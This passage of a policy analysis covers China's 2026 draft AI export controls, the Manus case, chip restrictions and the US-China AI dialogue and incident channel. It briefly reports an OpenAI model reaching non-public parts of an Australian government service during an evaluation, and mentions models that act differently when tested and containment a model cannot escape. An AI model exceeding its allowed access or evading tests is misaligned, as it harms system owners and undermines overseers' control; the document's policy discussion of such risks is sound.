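The prohibition was a formal, public decision, but an accompanying travel restriction is known only from the press. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the company's founders from leaving China during the review.

Washington has reviewed Chinese purchases of American technology companies for decades, and Beijing has often complained about it. The Manus decision went further in one respect, because the company had already moved to Singapore. Chinese officials evidently cared more about where engineers had developed the technology than about where the company was registered. A Fudan University institute called such relocations 洗澡式出海, roughly "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins before selling itself to foreigners.

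New State Council regulations on investment abroad took effect on 1 July, between the prohibition and Manus's announcement. 荣 explains that the regulations govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the export controls proposed in October define which technologies the government wants to keep.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had also told Chinese companies to stop using cybersecurity software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, which might send confidential information abroad.

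Both instructions were unpublished guidance, like the pressure on companies not to buy the H20. Washington published its order against DeepSeek, which was also narrower than the software instruction because it applied only to government agencies. Foreign suppliers can hardly challenge guidance they cannot read, and Beijing can easily relax it without admitting a change of policy, which may be part of its appeal.

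### The draft of 16 October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) groups the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries gave the public until 15 November to comment.

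The heaviest restrictions depend on a system's purpose or training data. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write and keep altering malicious code. They would also prohibit exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in China's data security law, and of high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work.

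Other models would need a licence because of their size or quality. According to 荣, a model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developers used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its abilities rank among the ten best in the world.

Agents have separate thresholds. One is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with at least 85 percent consistency and in no more than twice the time a single agent would need. Another is the ability to use at least 200 outside tools and pick the right one at least 90 percent of the time. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the list also includes voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their speech, and designs for AI chips built in stacked layers.

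China's controls depend as much on how a company supplies its AI abroad as on what it supplies. The commerce ministry said in a question-and-answer text carried by 凤凰网 that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Not a technology export |
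| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
| Exports technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |

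The ministry promised that companies with automatic licences could in effect export as soon as they filed. It would offer the same treatment to companies that do joint research abroad, help write international standards, or send chip designs to foreign factories. The last is a concession, since Chinese designers still need foreign factories for some of their chips. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, would get extra help with the exports needed for joint projects.

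The policy's registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the final catalogue comes into force, exporters must register the listed technologies with the ministry before exporting them, including in deals already under way. They must state who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what price. Registration applies to sales of intellectual property and to licences for use abroad. It also applies when a foreigner gains ownership or control of whoever holds the technology, so it would cover another deal like the one between Manus and Meta.

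The ministries had apparently considered stricter controls. In July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft did not restrict online access. The ministry says that it listened to the main companies, and it seems to have done so on online access.

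### The Chinese and American justifications

The commerce ministry argued mainly that AI that writes malicious code by itself could attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and it feared that "non-state actors or malicious entities" (非国家行为体或恶意实体) might acquire such AI. It also wanted to keep AI under human control. The ministry added that other major economies had similar controls and that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country.

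The ministry first cited dangerous uses, as American officials had when defending the October 2022 chip controls. The clearest difference is that Washington openly aimed its rules at China, whereas the Chinese draft applies to exports to every country, with easier terms for some partners. Washington also withheld goods that Chinese companies wanted and could not make, while Beijing proposed to withhold technology that its own companies had developed and left foreign customers free to use the results online.

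American officials also said that they wanted to keep as large a lead as possible. The Chinese ministry did not state this aim, but parts of the draft are hard to explain otherwise. For example, ranking tenth in the world instead of eleventh does not make a model dangerous. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which fits the aim of protecting valuable know-how better than that of stopping misuse. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives both protecting core technologies and national security as purposes of the change.

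The solar controls suggest the same motive. The ministry justified them by citing the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft, defence and uncrewed equipment. But one restricted item is the engineering of production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, which mostly goes into ordinary solar panels. If Washington had used these grounds to restrict an industry it dominated, Chinese officials would very likely have accused it of overstretching national security.

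The trade scholar Cui Fan defended the catalogue more frankly in Global Times. Cui argued that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it, directly or indirectly, to hand over its own technology, and that the catalogue helps to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the best of that technology. This is a reasonable defence of a country's economic interests, and American officials could use almost the same words about distillation.

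### Imitation, leverage or an older outlook

American influence is easiest to see in the details of the Chinese draft. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The Chinese draft uses the same threshold and has a similar exemption. There was a precedent in China's 2025 rare-earth controls, whose terms Mayer Brown (2025), an American law firm, compared to the American rules on foreign goods with American content. The ministry comes close to admitting that it learned from others when it refers to international practice.

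The case that China was retaliating is weaker than the case that it was copying a method. Beijing usually says so when it retaliates. On 5 August 2026 it announced five measures against the United States, including tighter controls on drone-related exports and penalties for seven American companies, and the commerce ministry presented them as a forced response to new American restrictions. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese export control centre CISTEC, lists the measures. The ministry described the October draft quite differently. It had also been consulting companies since July, so the American advisory on distillation in September cannot have prompted the work.

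The draft might still give Beijing something to bargain with, since the government can soften a draft without repealing anything. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, finds that China has increasingly refined its export controls to pursue strategic interests and has sought more leverage over critical technologies. The ministries have used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they gained a say in the sale by adding the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok depends on. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the 2026 draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might answer with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

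But China has much less leverage in AI than in rare earths. American factories cannot quickly replace Chinese magnets, while American companies have AI models at least as good as China's. Refusing to license a Chinese model would hurt customers in third countries and the Chinese company that wanted to serve them. China's leverage is mainly over takeovers and licensing deals in which an American buyer wants a particular team or technology.

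The remaining explanation is that Beijing would have wanted such controls whatever Washington did. The catalogue dates from 2001. In July 2025 the ministries added a technology for battery materials, removed three other items and changed one, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported. Zeng's work on the 2017 plan showed that Beijing treated AI as a security matter before the chip controls. Analysts quoted by Global Times said that China used to import most of its advanced technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect. But the new revision is hard to describe as "routine", because it adds 40 technologies and the previous one added only one.

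This older outlook probably best explains why China wanted controls at all, and the Manus case best explains why it wanted them in 2026. Manus had moved abroad with its core staff before any ministry intervened, and the registration rules would close that gap. The American rules offered a template and some political cover. Anthropic's Mythos may have been another American influence, though one that had little to do with trade policy. AsiaOne reports that it worried Beijing because it showed how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. If that is why malicious code is on the prohibited list, Chinese officials were reacting to what the model could do, and they might have reacted the same way to a Chinese one.

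### Open models under a licensing system

China's government encourages companies to publish their models, and low prices and open weights have won those companies many users abroad. The draft protects most of that business by exempting models that are already public. 荣 applies the draft to the leading models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below the size limit, but it ranks in the world's top ten and would be covered for that reason if DeepSeek had not published its weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

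财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that future releases can receive automatic licences, but a company whose new model passes a threshold would still have to file before publishing it. The filing looks like a formality at present, but the government would learn from it which models were about to leave the country, and officials would already have a procedure for stopping a particular model if they later became worried about it.

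The arrangement fits poorly with the ministry's argument about misuse. A company that installs a powerful model for a single known customer, such as a foreign bank, would need an ordinary licence, while a company that releases the same model to everyone, including criminals, could get an automatic one. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) drew attention to one such release, by Z.ai, at about the time of the draft. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The ministry could answer that the most dangerous tools are on the prohibited list, but a capable general model may do some of the same things. Beijing seems to have accepted some risk of misuse to gain foreign users and influence.

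Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that the July consultations involved balancing several priorities, including competitiveness and security risk. The podcast also noted that Washington was trying to limit the spread of Chinese models in the United States while Beijing was limiting their spread abroad.

The authorities quickly tried to reassure the industry. On 22 October the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for publishing their models and licensing them abroad. It said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek,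 so the registration gave the company no new market. The registrations did show that two well-known companies could get through the process within six days, though a small start-up with a foreign buyer might have a harder time.

### The risk of driving companies away

The Chinese experts Global Times interviewed all defended the draft. Specialists who advise companies were more guarded. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, warned that the registration rules covered much more than ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics also stressed the immediate duty to register, but added that most controls are not bans.

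Zeng had warned in another context that techno-nationalism could damage China's own AI industry, and the Manus decision shows one way this could happen. A Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave before writing any code, since moving to Singapore afterwards did not help Manus. Beijing would then lose the engineers as well as the technology. The controls could also keep some good companies in China by blocking the most lucrative way out, and it is too early to know which effect will be larger.

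## May to December 2026: an official AI dialogue alongside new chip restrictions

Chinese officials drafted the October 2026 export controls while reviving AI talks with Washington. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. The US Commerce Department announced a new chip restriction three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

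### The May agreement in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, after several tense weeks. The White House had issued its memo on distillation three weeks earlier, and the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

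The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but their governments' accounts differed on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed Boeing aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

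The White House wrote its fact sheet for American workers, farmers and manufacturers, who had little to gain from an AI dialogue. Leaving the dialogue out does not show that Washington was reluctant, since it went on to hold the talks. Beijing had more reason to publicize them. Guo called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", which presented China as the equal of a country that was trying to stay ahead of it. He also said the two should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance. Chinese officials often treat export controls as a development issue, so his wording left room to complain about them.

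Ten days after the summit, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance judged that the meeting had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Progress was slow at first. On 7 September the Chinese side said only that the two governments were keeping in touch about AI, the state news site 中国网 reported. American security agencies published their advisory on distillation the next day.

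### A first session inside the trade talks

The first AI session took place in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, when Vice Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to the eighth round of trade consultations with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 24 September, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.

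He Yadong described the talks on tariffs, the trade council and the existing truce at some length, but did not say what the officials had discussed about AI. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

In Geneva, a foreign ministry official had led the Chinese delegation, and the Americans had refused to negotiate over technology protection. In New York, officials discussed AI and tariffs in the same round, and the Chinese commerce ministry, which runs export licensing, reported the results. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan had expected the talks to go through trade negotiators. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier for Chinese officials to bring up chips. It also ties the AI dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January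 2027.

The Chinese foreign ministry seemed to regard the talks as another department's responsibility. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to 华尔街见闻, she suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it.

### The September agreement and its two names

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its summary of the visit late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical on AI. The two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The summaries differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by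 November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

The obvious difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentioned no such agreement. Xi may have politely accepted the term and his officials may then have ignored it, or the White House may have overstated a courtesy. Beijing's account of the November meeting also refers to AI.

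Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Read strictly, the American text covers only systems that may not exist yet, while the Chinese text could cover an ordinary chatbot or a faked video. If the two governments disagree about whether one of them should have reported an incident, each can point to its own version of the text.

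Neither leader treated AI as the main business of the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement after trade and narcotics and just before the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Xinhua reports this separately from the eight outcomes and does not connect it with AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

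The leaders' remarks show how far their public positions had moved since 2024. In Geneva, American officials worried about runaway AI, and their Chinese counterparts reportedly dismissed the worry as academic. In Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi also called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse. But Trump's treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel, so the president's remarks are a poor guide to what American negotiators wanted.

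### A warning channel without a threshold

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what either side should do after receiving a warning.

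In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An incident in June 2026 shows how this might happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

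If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion coming from an American AI company. Mao Ning had accused the United States in March of planting the means to disrupt Chinese infrastructure, and some of her colleagues would probably have assumed that the intrusion was deliberate. A quick American message might have calmed them. But someone in Washington would first have had to learn of the accident and decide that it was serious enough to report. Beijing would then have had to believe the explanation, even though a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. The channel would therefore work much better if officials had already agreed on what to report and what evidence to include.

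### What Yuyuan Tantian wanted from the November talks

On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, set out an agenda for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026). The post draws on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, the Californian state senator Jerry McNerney and leading participants in unofficial US-China talks, and judges cooperation more likely than a few months earlier. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations also said that time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. That source makes the post better evidence of official thinking than the account's usual commentary.

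It made three proposals:

- The two governments should agree on how to classify AI risks and grade their severity. They would have to decide, for example, which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. They should also decide what happens if one side fails to report.
- They should place AI governance in a wider framework of exchange between the two countries, in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

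The writer argued that the first proposal had to be adopted first, because governments that define "major risk" differently cannot coordinate their responses. The second would also help officials learn, since they could not see how the risks were changing without a record of reported cases. Aviation authorities learn from accidents in the same way. Reporting would also give the channel a use between emergencies.

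Yuyuan Tantian did not mention chips or export controls, or repeat its late August demand for proof that American companies faced the same rules. These omissions suggest that someone close to the negotiations wanted the November round to treat AI risk as a separate issue, though a single post does not prove that Beijing had dropped either demand.

The third proposal is the vaguest and probably the hardest for Washington to accept. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. China has wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance since at least 2023. The two governments can discuss incidents without resolving this disagreement, unless Beijing insists on including other countries from the start.

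McNerney had suggested that while federal cooperation might be slow, California could experiment first and build trust that others could extend. The state is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its rules would reach many of the models that worry Beijing. However, the American constitution limits the agreements states can make with foreign governments, and California could not notify Beijing of a military incident.

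### How the proposals compare with earlier research

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, had looked for the topics on which such talks might make the most progress. They read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages, and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each concerned. Two of them then graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

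Researchers found strong overlap between the two countries on only four topics. Both worry about unreliable systems and about users who cannot tell how a system works. Both also want to use AI to improve safety, and to consult companies, experts and the public. The proposals for the November talks mostly cover other topics.

| Proposal | Who made it | Closest topic in the study | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
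| Classify and grade AI risks | Yuyuan Tantian | Risk assessments | Weak |
| Set rules for reporting incidents | Yuyuan Tantian | Information disclosure | Weak |
| Bring AI into a wider framework of exchange | Yuyuan Tantian | International governance | Moderate, though both countries' statements are very broad |
| Check advanced systems before release | Bessent | Model evaluations | Moderate |

Going by the study, Yuyuan Tantian chose two of the harder topics. Chemical weapons show why grading risks could be difficult. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese institutions tended to treat help with dangerous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content. One research institute's safety test put it in the same category as gambling and pornography. In Biden's 2023 executive order, American officials instead considered how much AI would add to what a person could already do with the internet. If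 a chatbot recited a poison recipe that was already printed in library books, a Chinese evaluator might record a serious violation, while an American one might record almost no added risk.

But the comparison is less discouraging than it looks in the table. The study covers documents written for domestic use and deliberately excludes international declarations. "Information disclosure" therefore concerns how each country governs AI at home, which is weak evidence of what one government would tell another after an accident. Governments that regulate quite differently can still both want early warning.

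The study is also old for this field, since Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024. American executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Chinese thinking has also changed. The study found only some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, but in September 2025 a Chinese standards committee made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. A year later, a state media account said the two governments should define loss of control together.

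American specialists were more interested in testing models. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan suggested that engineers compare methods for measuring loss-of-control risks and for testing models that behave differently when they notice a test. They could also discuss how to build closed environments that a model cannot escape. None of this would require either country to limit its own AI. The suggestion has some support in the documents, where Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail.

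Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more as trust grew. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for reporting deadlines, with consequences for missing them, goes well beyond what any of the three expected.

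### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's new rule, announced on 16 November, requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Malaysia and four other countries. American officials can therefore refuse a sale if they expect the buyer to smuggle the chips into China or rent them to Chinese customers. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent time on them in a data centre abroad and train its models over the internet.

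The rule was aimed at China but applied directly to companies elsewhere, which is why Guo Jiakun complained of interference in trade between China and other countries. Guo also made an argument that had not been available in 2022, that the restrictions "run counter to the common understandings" between the two sides, according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry made the same argument, referring more specifically to the consensus between Xi and Trump, Global Times reported.

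Neither government's list of outcomes from May or September contains an American promise about chips. The ministry may have meant something said in private, or it may have meant that a new restriction violated the spirit of "strategic stability". The second complaint would be partly fair, because Washington acted three days before a summit and in the month when the AI talks were due. But exactly a month earlier, Beijing had published its own draft controls on AI exports and required companies to register such exports from that day. Chinese officials evidently did not think strategic stability ruled out new export controls of their own.

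Beijing may also have had trouble telling who spoke for Washington. Bessent's Treasury handled the talks, while Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department wrote the chip rules. Bessent had said publicly that his and Lutnick's views on chips differed, but after the rule came out he played this down and said both departments followed Trump's instructions. By 24 November the United States had also put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on an export blacklist, according to 财新网, which said one of them had links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

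The commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it did not say what they would be.

### Shenzhen and the pledge on military decisions

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

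The published summary does not mention chips, although two ministries had threatened retaliation over them two days earlier. In it, Xi asked only that each side address the other's concerns about trade. He may have said more privately, but in public Beijing left the complaint to its ministries and did not let it disrupt the summit. At Woodside in 2023, by contrast, Xi himself had raised export controls with Biden, and Chinese officials had published what he said.

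Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese summary does not confirm Bessent's version. Xi's sentence on human control is about AI in general and does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions. 财新网's headline on the meeting uses the same general wording, and no Chinese official is known to have repeated what Bessent said. Only the American side has described this agreement, whereas both governments affirmed the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons.

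Bessent may still have reported the pledge accurately. Chinese summaries of leaders' meetings are short, and the pledge would fit what the Chinese defence ministry said in March about keeping humans in charge of military AI. Or he may have turned Xi's general phrase into a military commitment. His descriptions varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would let the drone choose its targets once a general had ordered the operation.

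The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by an AI system. Until the two governments publish a common text, neither can easily hold the other to the pledge.

### Whether the November round took place

There is no public record of the AI dialogue meeting in November. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that month that the two governments had "begun that important work" by setting up the dialogue (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He described how the talks would be organized but did not report a completed round. A week later the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for 财新网, still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month.

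Officials may have met without announcing it; the Chinese commerce ministry disclosed the September session only after the trade talks had ended. Or the governments may have let the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen replace the round. No agreed risk grades, reporting rules or staffing for the channel had become public by early December. The leaders expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gave their officials another natural deadline.

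Abiri also wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent had also named checks before release as a subject for the talks, along with human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary of the September agreement listed neither, but China already requires companies to file their models with a regulator before launch. Abiri thought the main obstacle was an idea that had become American policy. Bessent's agenda suggests that some American officials were more flexible about this, at least when dealing with China.

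### American warnings, sincere or self-serving

In the weeks before the September agreement, prominent Americans in technology and politics called for stricter regulation of AI, and some company leaders wanted to slow its development. Chinese readers could take these calls as sincere warnings from people who knew the technology well. They could also suspect that the leading companies wanted to stop the race while they were ahead.

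The Chinese government's published summaries of the talks mention neither the calls nor the idea of a slowdown. Yuyuan Tantian's October post comes closer to the first interpretation, since its writer consulted a former OpenAI engineer and wanted both governments to prepare for models that escape control. But the same account had attacked Anthropic five weeks earlier. Its writers seem to have accepted that the danger was real without trusting the companies that warned of it.

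The suspicion predated the calls. In early 2025, a Chinese investment blogger had understood Anthropic's Dario Amodei to mean that holding China back came before safety work. Bessent gave that view new support on 20 November, in the same interview in which he described the pledge on military AI. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who read both of Bessent's remarks could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted shared limits on some uses of AI but no limit on its own progress.

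How a slowdown would affect China depends on how far behind it is. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A joint pause would therefore leave China much less far behind than it would have before. But China might expect to overtake the United States soon if it is catching up this quickly, and would then have more to lose by stopping.

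### What the talks cost Beijing

Some Western analysts think Beijing mainly wants time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggested after the May summit that Xi's talk of strategic stability was meant to prolong the trade truce, and that Beijing hoped to head off new American tariffs and export controls. The analysis covered the summit as a whole, but a sceptic can easily apply it to AI. By December, China had not publicly accepted any limit on its models, its chip industry or its armed forces in exchange for the talks. It had gained recognition as an equal, and could argue that new American restrictions betrayed the leaders' understanding. The foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), but this did not commit China to anything.

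This is largely right about the cost so far, but less convincing as a complete account of Beijing's motives. If Chinese leaders hoped that talking would prevent new export controls, the chip rule of 16 November ended that hope, yet Xi still called for coordination on AI safety three days later. Beijing had suspended other talks in 2022 and 2024 to show its anger over Taiwan. It did not suspend talks over the chip rule, though it may simply have wanted to protect the tariff truce.

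Washington also gave up little for the talks. It kept its chip controls, added to them, and promised only to exchange views and warnings. Chan argued that even a limited official dialogue is worth having, because people on the Chinese side need a "green light from the top" to engage. If so, the leaders' approval could let Chinese engineers and regulators discuss testing methods with Americans in ways that unofficial meetings don't allow.

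Reporting rules would have serious drawbacks for both governments. A government that reports a runaway model admits a failure, reveals something about what its laboratories can do, and gives its rival material for the next accusation. Yuyuan Tantian wanted deadlines for such reports and some penalty for withholding them. If Chinese negotiators propose those terms, they will be offering something the sceptics do not expect them to give.

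## How much did American measures change China's course?

Several explanations could account for China's harder line since 2018. Researchers can test them against when China made its decisions, how the companies Washington restricted behaved, and what Beijing did when Washington relented.

### Three hypotheses

There are three hypotheses about why China's course hardened, and they make different predictions. The first is that American measures caused it, because Beijing learned from losing chips and suppliers not to depend on the United States. The second is that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway, since it treated AI as a security matter before the chip controls. The third is that China's leaders used American pressure to win support from ministries, companies and the public for plans they already had.

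| Hypothesis | When policy changes | Who changes most | What happens if Washington relaxes a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction: American measures caused the hardening | Soon after each measure | Companies and fields that lost access | Purchases recover and the drive for self-reliance weakens |
| Continuity: China would have pursued self-reliance anyway | Gradually, beginning before 2018 | Fields that China's own plans favour, restricted or not | Very little |
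| Mobilization: leaders used American pressure to promote existing plans | The goals are old, but publicity, laws and money grow suddenly after a measure | Ministries and companies that had resisted the plans | Officials keep stressing the danger |

All three can be partly true, and some evidence fits more than one. If Beijing spends more on chips just after a new American control, it may be reacting to the control or using it to justify a budget it had already drafted.

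### What the H20 refusal shows

The loss of access to American chips does not seem to be the only reason China has pursued self-reliance. When Washington agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering it. If companies had turned to Huawei, and officials had supported it, only because Nvidia's chips were unavailable, H20 purchases should have climbed back towards the million or more that Nvidia sold in China in 2024.

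This counts against a simple version of the reaction hypothesis, at least for the government. Many companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, as the later prices of H200 servers showed.

Continuity with earlier policy explains the government's behaviour better. By January 2026, when Washington eased its rules on the H200, Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers, according to the newsletter AI Central. But continuity doesn't easily explain why Beijing let Nvidia sell so many H20s in 2024. Officials may have been waiting until Huawei could make enough chips to replace them.

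An effort to mobilize the public could explain why the Cyberspace Administration publicly questioned Nvidia about a backdoor without publishing evidence of one. A public warning gives companies a patriotic reason to accept a worse chip. But officials applied much of the pressure on buyers in private, which does little to mobilize the public.

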